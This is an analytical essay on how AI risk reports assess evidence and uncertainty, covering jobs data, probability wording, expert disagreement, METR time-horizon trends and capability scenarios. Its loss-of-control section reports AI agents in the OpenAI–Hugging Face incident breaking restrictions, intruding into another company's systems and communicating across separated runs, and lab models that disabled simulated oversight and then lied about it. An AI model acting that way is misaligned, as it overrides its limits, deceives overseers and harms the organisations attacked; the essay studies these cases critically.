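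The UN panel attributed the contrast to institutions. Danish labour institutions may well have softened the effects, but these two studies can't show that, because they differ in age group and method as well as country. Bengio and colleagues also cite a national US study that found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Evidently, employment can fall among a country's young workers without affecting the total.

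It is less certain that AI caused the fall among young Americans. The fall began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after years of heavy hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen still found the effect after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms. This weakens the other explanations but does not rule them out, because a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior receptionists.

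Some other evidence points to AI. In Britain, firms highly exposed to AI have slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. On one online freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, while another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. The timing is more persuasive in freelance markets, which react quickly because clients can stop buying at any time. Salaried employment may not follow the same course. Employers' explanations are weaker evidence. The UN panel warned of "AI washing", in which companies make false or exaggerated claims about AI, and thought it a particular problem when companies publicly attribute layoffs to the technology.

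### Loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, in the press release for the UN panel's first thematic brief, Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to loss of control had come together in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The two documents define loss of control differently, so the second statement is not a complete reversal of the first.

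The February report defines loss of control as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term more broadly, for any case where people cannot dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. If an agent ignored its instructions all weekend until an engineer noticed on Monday and shut it down, this would arguably meet the panel's definition, because nobody could reliably direct the agent while it was running. It would not meet the February definition, because the engineer regained control easily.

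Some experts think that loss of control in the February sense could end in human extinction. A minister who applies that severity to the panel's broader definition might conclude that humanity came close to extinction in the summer of 2026, which neither document supports.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes a better approach, grading loss of control by its severity and duration. The incident would be towards the mild end of such a scale, because people stopped it and the known damage was limited.

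The three conditions are also a matter of degree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists them as a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and the February report used nearly the same three. The agents were clearly capable enough to compromise parts of two companies' systems, but surviving a determined effort by governments and companies to shut an agent down would take much greater capabilities. All three conditions were present in the summer, but at a level that still allowed people to regain control.

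The incident is still important evidence. Before it, most evidence that AI systems would undermine human control came from laboratories. For example, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Sceptics could reasonably object that the researchers had set up the situation to produce the behaviour. OpenAI, however, was not trying to produce an intrusion at Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, OpenAI's agents also communicated across runs meant to stay separate, and the systems they compromised were real.

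However, these agents were being trained or tested on cybersecurity tasks, so attacking computers was already part of their work. An agent that handles invoices might be much less likely to behave this way, but we can't tell how much less from this incident.

The brief concludes that greater capability can help misaligned systems discover loopholes and hide what they are doing, and that stopping this incident does not prove people will keep control of more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control. The press release goes further, stating that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident, at a company that had overlooked basic security practices, is not enough to establish that.

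Tucker and colleagues criticised the brief from the other side. They argued that the agents had not technically failed, because agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate options and weakly enforced rules should be expected to take harmful shortcuts. This is a reasonable account of the incident, but it doesn't show that the agents were aligned. According to the February report, an imperfectly specified goal is a standard cause of misalignment. A company can be to blame for a misaligned agent.

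Their objection to the brief's use of the agents' written reasoning is stronger. The brief compares some of this text to "motivated reasoning" in people and suggests that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues replied that language models produce text that is plausible given their training and the context, so the text may not reveal why an agent acted. Records of what the agents did are much less open to this objection. An assessor can therefore be more confident that the agents got past restrictions than that they "knowingly" broke the rules, as the press release puts it. Assessors could give written reasoning more weight if researchers showed that it reliably predicts what agents do next.

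The cause of the incident is also less certain than the events. OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review would be brief and cover specific questions, and that METR had said it was not a comprehensive investigation of root causes. Without an investigation as thorough as those governments conduct after plane crashes, it will be difficult to say which change in training or security would have prevented this incident.

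### Turning evidence gaps into studies

Bengio's February report has a short passage on evidence gaps in each of its sections on risk, and the July report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ends with a list of gaps. These are among the most useful parts of both reports. The panel's list includes jobs and biological misuse but not cyberattacks or loss of control. The panel described the entries as examples, so a subject's absence from the list doesn't mean that the evidence on it is good.

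The gap passages would be more useful if they described the study that would fill each gap and explained how its results would change the assessment. In biology, if a large new trial found that 30% of novices with a current model completed the core tasks, against 6% of those with only the internet, that would justify much more concern about novices. If the same proportion of each group completed them, that would justify less concern. A funder could act on an entry like that, and readers could later check whether the assessors had revised the assessment as they said they would. The table below suggests a study for each of the four risks.

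| Risk | Best evidence | Weakest link | Study that would most change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Documented use by criminals and state-linked groups, and AI's discovery of unknown flaws in widely used software | Whether AI increases total damage once defenders use it too | Investigate a random sample of breaches for AI use, and compare losses at organisations that received AI defence tools earlier and later |
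| Biological weapons | The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues | Too few novices finished to detect moderate help, and the models date from mid-2025 | A larger trial with current models that includes trained biologists and has tasks more people can finish |
| Jobs | Employment data from the United States and Denmark | Whether AI caused the fall among young workers | One method applied in several countries, linking each firm's use of AI to its hiring by age |
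| Loss of control | The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident | The step from an incident that people stopped to one that they could not stop | Independent tests of current agents on ordinary work, recording how often they break restrictions and how reliably people can stop them |

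## Stating uncertainty in words and numbers

After assessors have sorted the evidence on a risk, they have to tell a minister how sure they are. If they call a harm "unlikely", they may mean a 5% chance while the minister assumes 30%. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have tried to prevent such misunderstandings by agreeing in advance what these words mean.

### The IPCC scales and the British yardstick

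*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two separate scales: confidence, which describes in words how well founded a finding is, and likelihood, which is the probability of an event or result.

To reach a confidence level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings form a grid of nine boxes, with confidence rising towards robust evidence and high agreement. The five confidence levels are very low, low, medium, high and very high. No formula converts a box into a level, so two teams with the same ratings could reasonably choose different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and give no confidence level.

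Authors should describe a quantity only as precisely as their knowledge allows. If they can't tell whether an effect is positive or negative, they give only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and describe what would lead to each result. If they know the direction but not the size, they add a confidence level where they can. If they can give a range, they add a probability, and they give a full distribution if statistics or a formal survey of experts supports one. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact.

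The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. According to the government, Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first version in the early 2000s.

| IPCC term | Probability | UK term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |
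| Very likely | 90–100% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, while the British ones have gaps between them. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to a British analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. An AI report that used either vocabulary without giving the numbers would mislead some officials who read it.

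Neither scale is much use for rare catastrophes. A "remote chance" could be one in 25 or one in a million, and the IPCC's lowest term doesn't distinguish between probabilities below 1%. These differences matter for a harm that could kill millions of people, so assessors should give a number or a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100".

British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They then explain what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it. An analyst can therefore call an event "likely" with low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally expect confidence to be high when a likelihood is given, and readers can assume it is high if no confidence level is stated. The British practice suits AI better, because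 few findings about future AI systems would meet the IPCC's standard and the subject changes quickly.

Two other IPCC practices are worth copying. Authors write a "traceable account" in the chapter, explaining how they got from the evidence to the rating, so critics can identify the step they reject. They also consider rating causes and effects separately. An AI assessor might have high confidence that an agent nobody could shut down would do serious damage, but low confidence that such an agent will exist by 2030. If both claims shared one rating, readers couldn't tell which was in doubt.

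Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely exclusively on assumptions. The claim that some current agents get past restrictions is based on records of what they did, but a claim that much more capable agents will do the same relies partly on an assumption about how developers will train them.

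### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms as the IPCC intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest probabilities the sentence could mean.

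One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group seeing the IPCC's full range and the other a narrower one. The results below combine the first two groups, whose sentences had no numbers, into one group and the last two into another.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate without numbers | Median estimate with numbers |
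|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentences, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Interpretations also varied a lot, with a quarter of the volunteers taking "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing numbers in the sentences helped, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's range, down from 53%.

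The table of definitions helped much less. Excluding "more likely than not", the share of volunteers' ranges that fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions rose only from 6% to about 14%. An AI report that defined its terms on page 10 and then used them without numbers for 100 pages would probably help readers about as little.

A much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same general result in a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought the estimates closer to the intended meanings and made them more similar across languages. Translation can make the problem worse, which matters for an international report. *Lost in translation* (2013) found that Chinese readers departed much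 further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did.

These errors could distort AI policy. If readers pull every term towards 50%, they will underestimate the likelihood of harms that assessors call very likely and overestimate the likelihood of those that assessors call very unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people also interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, which may complicate the problem further.

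Basing definitions on how people ordinarily use the terms also helps. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015), readers understood such definitions better than those then in use at the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. In the climate test, about 40% of responses matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most responses still didn't match, so better definitions don't remove the need to print the numbers.

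In *Never Say "Not"*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the Illinois data and found that negative terms such as "unlikely" cause extra problems. "A 10% chance that the safeguard fails" is therefore probably safer than "the safeguard is very unlikely to fail". Assessors can add that the safeguard has a 90% chance of working, because people react differently when the same risk is stated as a chance of success.

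None of these studies tested ministers reading about AI. Officials who use such reports every week may do better than volunteers paid $10 to take part. But journalists and legislators will also read an assessment's summary, and many of them will never have seen the definitions.

### What the AI reports use instead

Neither the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* nor the UN panel's July report sets out a likelihood or confidence scale in its opening pages. The February report's glossary defines "risk" and "probabilistic", but not "likely" or "plausible".

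Bengio and colleagues use "likely" and "very likely". They write, for example, that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". A reader used to IPCC reports would take this as at least a 66% chance, and one used to British intelligence reports as 55% to 75%. Bengio and colleagues may have meant something else. The sentence also gives no date, which makes the prediction hard to prove wrong.

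"Plausible" is vaguer still. In the executive summary, it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly everything that might happen. An official planning a country's electricity supply can't tell from the word whether dramatic acceleration has a 2% chance or a 40% chance. The chapter adds that there is "little expert consensus" on which course is most likely. That explains the lack of a ranking, but the official still can't tell how widely the experts' estimates differ.

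"Experts disagree" could describe an even split or one dissenter among a hundred. It also leaves unclear whether the experts dispute the evidence or are using different definitions. "Could not rule out" is compatible with any probability above zero.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister can't tell from this how probable a catastrophe is, how soon it might come or how many of the 40 members consider it a serious possibility. The UK government advises British analysts to avoid wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because it implies a judgement without making it clear. The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, which would be true whether an agent disobeyed once in a million tasks or every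 day.

These phrases are sometimes the best available. If nobody has studied a question, "we do not know" is more honest than an adjective from a scale. But readers need to be able to tell whether nobody has studied the subject, good studies conflict, or the authors could not agree.

### Rewriting one sentence

The executive summary of the February report includes this sentence: "Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI assistance remains uncertain." It could mean that there is little evidence, that strong evidence points both ways or that the answer differs between banks and hospitals. Using the IPCC's ratings and the evidence available in February 2026, the authors could have written:

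> AI systems can find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can fix (robust evidence, high agreement, high confidence). It is unclear which side will gain more overall (limited evidence, low agreement). Defenders will probably do better if developers give them the strongest models first, and worse if hospitals and power companies cannot reliably check AI security tools before using them.

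This version separates what researchers know from what they don't. The second sentence has no confidence level because even the direction of the effect is unclear. The last two sentences give a minister something to act on, such as early access for defenders or standards for security tools.

The ratings assume that the writers know how much experts agree. The cyberattack chapter reports no survey on this question, so "low agreement" is a guess here. The writers would have to ask specialists before publishing it, and one benefit of the format is that it forces them to ask.

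A checkable version needs a measure, a date and a source of data. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

> There is a 60% chance that the national insurers' association will report a larger share of insured firms claiming for a cyberattack in 2028 than in 2026. The authors' individual estimates ranged from 35% to 80%. Confidence is low because the data cover few years and AI tools are changing quickly.

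Anyone can check this in 2029. One outcome would not show whether 60% was a good estimate, but the outcomes of many such forecasts would show whether the authors' probabilities were reliable. A finance ministry could also use the number to decide how much to spend on protection. If the next edition gave 75%, readers would know that the authors had become more worried, whereas the phrase "remains uncertain" could stay in the report for years while their opinion shifted a lot.

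This version relies on stronger assumptions than the first. Insured firms may differ from the rest of the economy, and insurers may change what counts as a claim. More importantly, claims could rise because of a war or a recession even if AI had helped defenders more than attackers. The forecast covers a narrower question than the one the minister asked, so it should appear alongside the first version, not replace it.

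### Objections to formal scales

Many scientists worry about false precision. A figure of 60% looks calculated even if eight people estimated it in ten minutes. British analysts use words for this reason, since most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data. But readers assign their own numbers to vague words, as the Illinois volunteers did. Authors can avoid false precision by giving a wide range and explaining its basis. If their honest range for a risk is 0.1% to 30%, the minister should know that, because it means the authors can neither dismiss the risk nor call it probable.

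Headlines will often drop the range. Authors can make this harder by publishing no midpoint when they have no good reason to prefer one.

A single rating may also hide real disagreement, but an undefined word hides it even more thoroughly than a number. Budescu and colleagues point out that verbal terms help authors bridge their differences. Ten authors who privately hold ten different probabilities may all accept "likely". With a numerical scale, they can at least publish the spread.

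Groups also tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts. They warn that authors can also stick too closely to earlier estimates. This is a particular danger for an annual AI report whose last edition is out of date.

Agreeing on wording also takes time. The UN panel wrote its first report in three months, and 40 people could easily spend a day deciding whether one harm is "likely" or "very likely". Government delegates would probably take longer, because the choice might affect their budgets. Neither AI body needs governments to approve its text, though, and each could limit formal ratings to the ten or so findings that matter most for policy. Authors could submit estimates privately, discuss the largest differences for an hour and publish whatever spread remained. This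 might well be quicker than drafting a sentence vague enough for everyone to accept.

The objection that readers will confuse the two scales is harder to answer. A minister may take "low confidence that AI will cause mass unemployment" to mean that mass unemployment is unlikely, when it means that the evidence is poor. "The evidence is too weak to say whether AI will cause mass unemployment" would be clearer. In a summary for ministers, a plain statement about the evidence is usually better than a confidence label, and the formal rating can go in the chapter.

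### Reporting a split between experts

Suppose ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 2% and another ten put it at 60%. Their average is 31%, which none of them believes. The average can still be a useful forecast, but a minister who sees only the 31% will not know that the experts have two incompatible views of how the world works.

Bengio and colleagues report one disagreement between forecasters well. Researchers asked two groups how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The report gives both figures instead of averaging them to 14%. It adds that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long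 projects. Readers can therefore watch for success on such projects, which would apparently bring the lower estimate close to the higher one. The report would have been better if it had also given the spread within each group, since a median can hide disagreement among its members.

The report also explains why economists disagree about jobs. Some expect new jobs to replace those that AI eliminates, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. The report attributes this partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A labour minister can follow evidence on both points, but the report doesn't include how many economists hold each view, so a reader may assume an even split.

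On loss of control, the authors attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. These reasons would be more useful with numbers attached, and with an event defined precisely enough that everyone is answering the same question. The UN panel, for instance, could ask its members how probable it is that, before 2031, an AI system will keep running for a week after its developer tries to shut it down. It could then publish a paragraph like this one, again with invented figures:

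Of the 40 members, 12 put the probability below 1%, 17 put it between 1% and 10%, and 8 put it above 10%. Three declined to give a number because they thought the evidence too weak. Members with high estimates mostly expected agents to become able to copy themselves to other computers, while those with low estimates mostly expected companies to detect and block such attempts. Independent tests of both abilities would do most to narrow the difference.

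Members could answer anonymously to reduce the pressure on those whose governments or employers dislike the result. The panel should also explain how it chose the people it asked, because a group with more safety researchers might well give higher figures than one with more economists. The paragraph should also mention the three who declined. If the panel left them out, readers would think that everyone considered the question answerable, and if it counted them as 50%, it would attribute to them a view they don't hold.

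## Projecting capabilities with trends and scenarios

Officials planning a power grid or a retraining programme need some idea of what AI will be able to do in a few years. Assessors can extend a trend, which gives a number for a chosen date, or write scenarios, which describe several possible futures. Neither method requires asking a panel of forecasters for probabilities.

### The arithmetic of steady doubling

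Many measures of AI have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. If a quantity starts at H0 and doubles every d months, its value after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Bengio and colleagues extended the trend in time horizons this way in February 2026. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They started from software tasks of about 30 minutes, at 80% success, and applied a doubling time of seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for the evaluation organisation METR, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table starts from 30 minutes and applies each rate.

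| Time from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 5 hours |
| 2 years | 5.4 hours | 51 hours |
| 3 years | 18 hours | 510 hours |
| 4 years | 58 hours | 5,200 hours |

The two rates amount to growth of about 3.3-fold and tenfold a year. The projections differ by a factor of three after one year and almost 90 after four, so a small disagreement about the doubling time becomes a very large one about capabilities in 2030. The last figure in the table is equivalent to about two and a half years of full-time work.

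The table also mixes two measurements. The 30-minute figure is for 80% success on METR's earlier tasks, while the 3.6-month figure is for 50% success on a largely software-based set to which METR had added harder tasks. METR has found very similar trends at both success rates, so mixing them is good enough for an illustration. An assessment should still give the success rate and task set with every horizon, because a reader who compares a 50% figure from one year with an 80% figure from another will get the growth badly wrong.

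Units can mislead too. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the seven-month doubling trend continued, AI systems would be able to complete tasks lasting "several days" by 2030. This could mean working days or calendar days. A working week is 40 hours and a calendar week is 168, a difference of about two doublings.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes its procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. METR then gives the tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on tasks of different lengths.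 One way to write that curve is:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + (h / H50)^b)

Here h is the time a human takes to complete a task, H50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

For the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a time horizon of about 2.5 hours at 50% success, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. If the success curve passes through 50% at 2.5 hours and 80% at 30 minutes, it reaches 99% at tasks of about 45 seconds. This last figure is only a rough indication, as METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

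The success rate an agent needs depends on who is using it. A programmer who checks every result can benefit from an agent that fails half the time, but a payroll office can't. A criminal who can retry freely may need only a 20% success rate. Repeated attempts don't always help, though. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon of a little over two hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

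The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor. An experienced employee who knows the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of that employee's work.

### When trends mislead

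Trends become unreliable once the best models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the five-hour figure were exact, that interval would be consistent with a doubling time anywhere from about three weeks to two and a half years.

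METR had too few long tasks to measure long time horizons reliably. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added much longer tasks in November, and on these the best public models reached up to 27 hours at 50% success. A trend line joining the old and new measurements partly reflects the change of tasks, and METR had already found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks it included.

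The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the formula, if every human time is twice as long as it should be, H0 and H(t) both double and d stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

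Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some past growth may look more impressive than it was. But this can't explain the rapid growth in time horizons at 50% success since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

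Forecasters also have to choose which years of data to fit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found the seven-month doubling time in data from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A forecaster who fits only recent data assumes that this faster growth will last, while one who fits the whole period assumes, in effect, that reasoning models gave a temporary boost. The data can't yet settle which assumption is right, so an assessment should show both forecasts.

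### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, missing information and disputes about what counts as good work. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar exponential trends but widely varying horizons. A labour ministry could therefore apply the growth rate to another occupation with some caution, but it should not assume the same number of hours.

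The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no such marker for research ideas, and it may take months to find out whether an idea is good.

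AI companies' data on their own research suggest that AI models perform much worse at real work than tests indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with those estimated for the same models from a general index of AI capability. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on research tasks of about 12 minutes.

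That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Researchers sometimes give agents tasks that are impossible or badly described. If this were true of more than a fifth of tasks, no agent could reach 80% success at any length. The gap is smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap is still large, although at a doubling time of 3.6 months it equals only a year of progress. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly. If so, the gap is widening, and the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when AI will do the same work inside companies.

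### One growth rate and two compute projections

The February report also projects growth in compute, the computing power used to train a model. In their summary of key information on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that compute for the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. About a page later, they write that the current trend would bring roughly 3,000 times today's compute.

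Both figures appear to come from fivefold growth a year, which gives 125-fold growth over three years (5³) and 3,125-fold over five (5⁵). The difference is therefore probably two years of growth. The larger figure fits a count from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. The smaller one would fit a count from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030, but the passage gives no starting date. The chapter considers growth at the current rate feasible until about 2030, so 125-fold is not a physical ceiling, even though the sentence mentions limits on energy, chips and data.

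The 25-fold difference between the two projections matters to a regulator who wants a rule to cover only the largest models. The largest training runs have already passed 10²⁶ operations. From there, 125-fold growth would take them to about 10²⁸, and 3,125-fold growth to about 3 × 10²⁹. A threshold that covered a handful of models under the first projection might cover dozens under the second.

A third figure in the same chapter is 10,000-fold growth at existing rates from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to 2030. That is about 3.7-fold a year over seven years, while fivefold growth a year would give nearly 80,000-fold. Assessors could prevent this confusion by printing the starting value, starting date, yearly rate and end date with each projection.

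Compute is also only one input, and developers have needed less of it over time to get the same performance. Bengio and colleagues say the amount needed falls by a factor of two to six each year, which compounds to a factor of between 32 and about 7,800 over five years. Elsewhere they write that the upper end of current estimates would allow equivalent models with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But at sixfold a year, the reduction would pass 100 in under three years, so here too the yearly rate and the 2030 projection don't seem to match.

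Capability doesn't grow in proportion to compute. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which ten times the compute improves a model's technical scores by a fairly predictable amount. These laws are patterns in past data and could stop holding. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as they predicted, but the company still discontinued it.

Money may run short before electricity or chips do. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a current leading training run costs about $500 million. If that cost kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate they gave in their earlier report, one run would cost about $260 billion after five years. That is more than half of the spending OpenAI has announced for its whole data-centre programme. Investors might pay it if AI were earning enough by then. If they didn't, compute would grow more slowly, and time horizons probably would too.

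A curve fitted to past data gives little warning of such a limit, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early years. METR considered fitting a levelling-off curve to time horizons but decided against it, because it had seen no slowdown and tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling. That choice was sensible, but the resulting trend gives almost no information about when growth will stop.

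### The OECD's four scenarios

Scenarios are useful because they describe what happens if a trend does not continue. The table sets out the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, as Bengio and colleagues reported them.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Pathway after 2025 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need detailed prompts and checking | Existing methods hit fundamental limits, perhaps because larger training runs bring little or investment drops sharply | Passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots |
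| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that remember relevant facts and correct some errors, but are poor at learning new skills | Larger models still bring gains, but reasoning systems generalise less well than developers hoped and investors see lower returns | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones |
| Progress continues | Work as expert collaborators on many professional tasks that take people a month, with high-level human direction | Compute and data keep growing, and developers overcome current weaknesses such as learning on the job | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades |
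| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad strategic goals, though robots mostly lag behind people | Continued scaling combines with major new algorithms and growing help from AI in building AI | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new methods arrived |

The OECD based its scenarios on current trends and uncertainties, drawing on experts and published evidence. For each scenario, it described mostly the same abilities, including memory, learning, long tasks and physical work, and the technical and economic conditions that could lead to it. Readers can therefore compare the scenarios ability by ability, which is harder when each is a separate narrative.

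The historical analogues are the weakest part of the argument. An engineer in 1955 who extended the trend in aircraft speeds would have been badly wrong. The example is a good warning about extending trends, but it isn't evidence that AI will level off, because there are so many technologies that an author can find one to match almost any curve.

In *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the UK Government Office for Science instead built five scenarios for 2030 from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how geopolitics develops. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", for example, companies automate jobs and the public turns against AI. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different people misuse a wide range of systems.

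The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how fast capabilities improve. This makes them easy to compare with new test results, and together they cover nearly the whole range from no progress to very fast progress. But they don't show a minister how the same technology might lead to different societies. Showing this is the main strength of the British approach, though its authors had to leave out most of the possibilities. Five uncertainties with just two settings each would give 32 combinations, and the authors used their judgement to choose five to describe.

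### Scenarios without probabilities

The OECD did not assign probabilities to its four scenarios. Experts disagreed about which was most likely, so any percentages would have depended heavily on whom the OECD asked. Each added detail also makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written, so a probability makes sense only for a broad class of outcomes, such as "progress slower than in 2020–2025".

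Ministers might ignore a scenario if the report labelled it unlikely, which is one reason to leave out probabilities. If the report had given acceleration a 10% chance, some departments would have planned as though the chance were zero. Leaving out probabilities also lets people who disagree about them discuss what they would do in each scenario, and lets an intergovernmental body publish before its experts agree on the odds.

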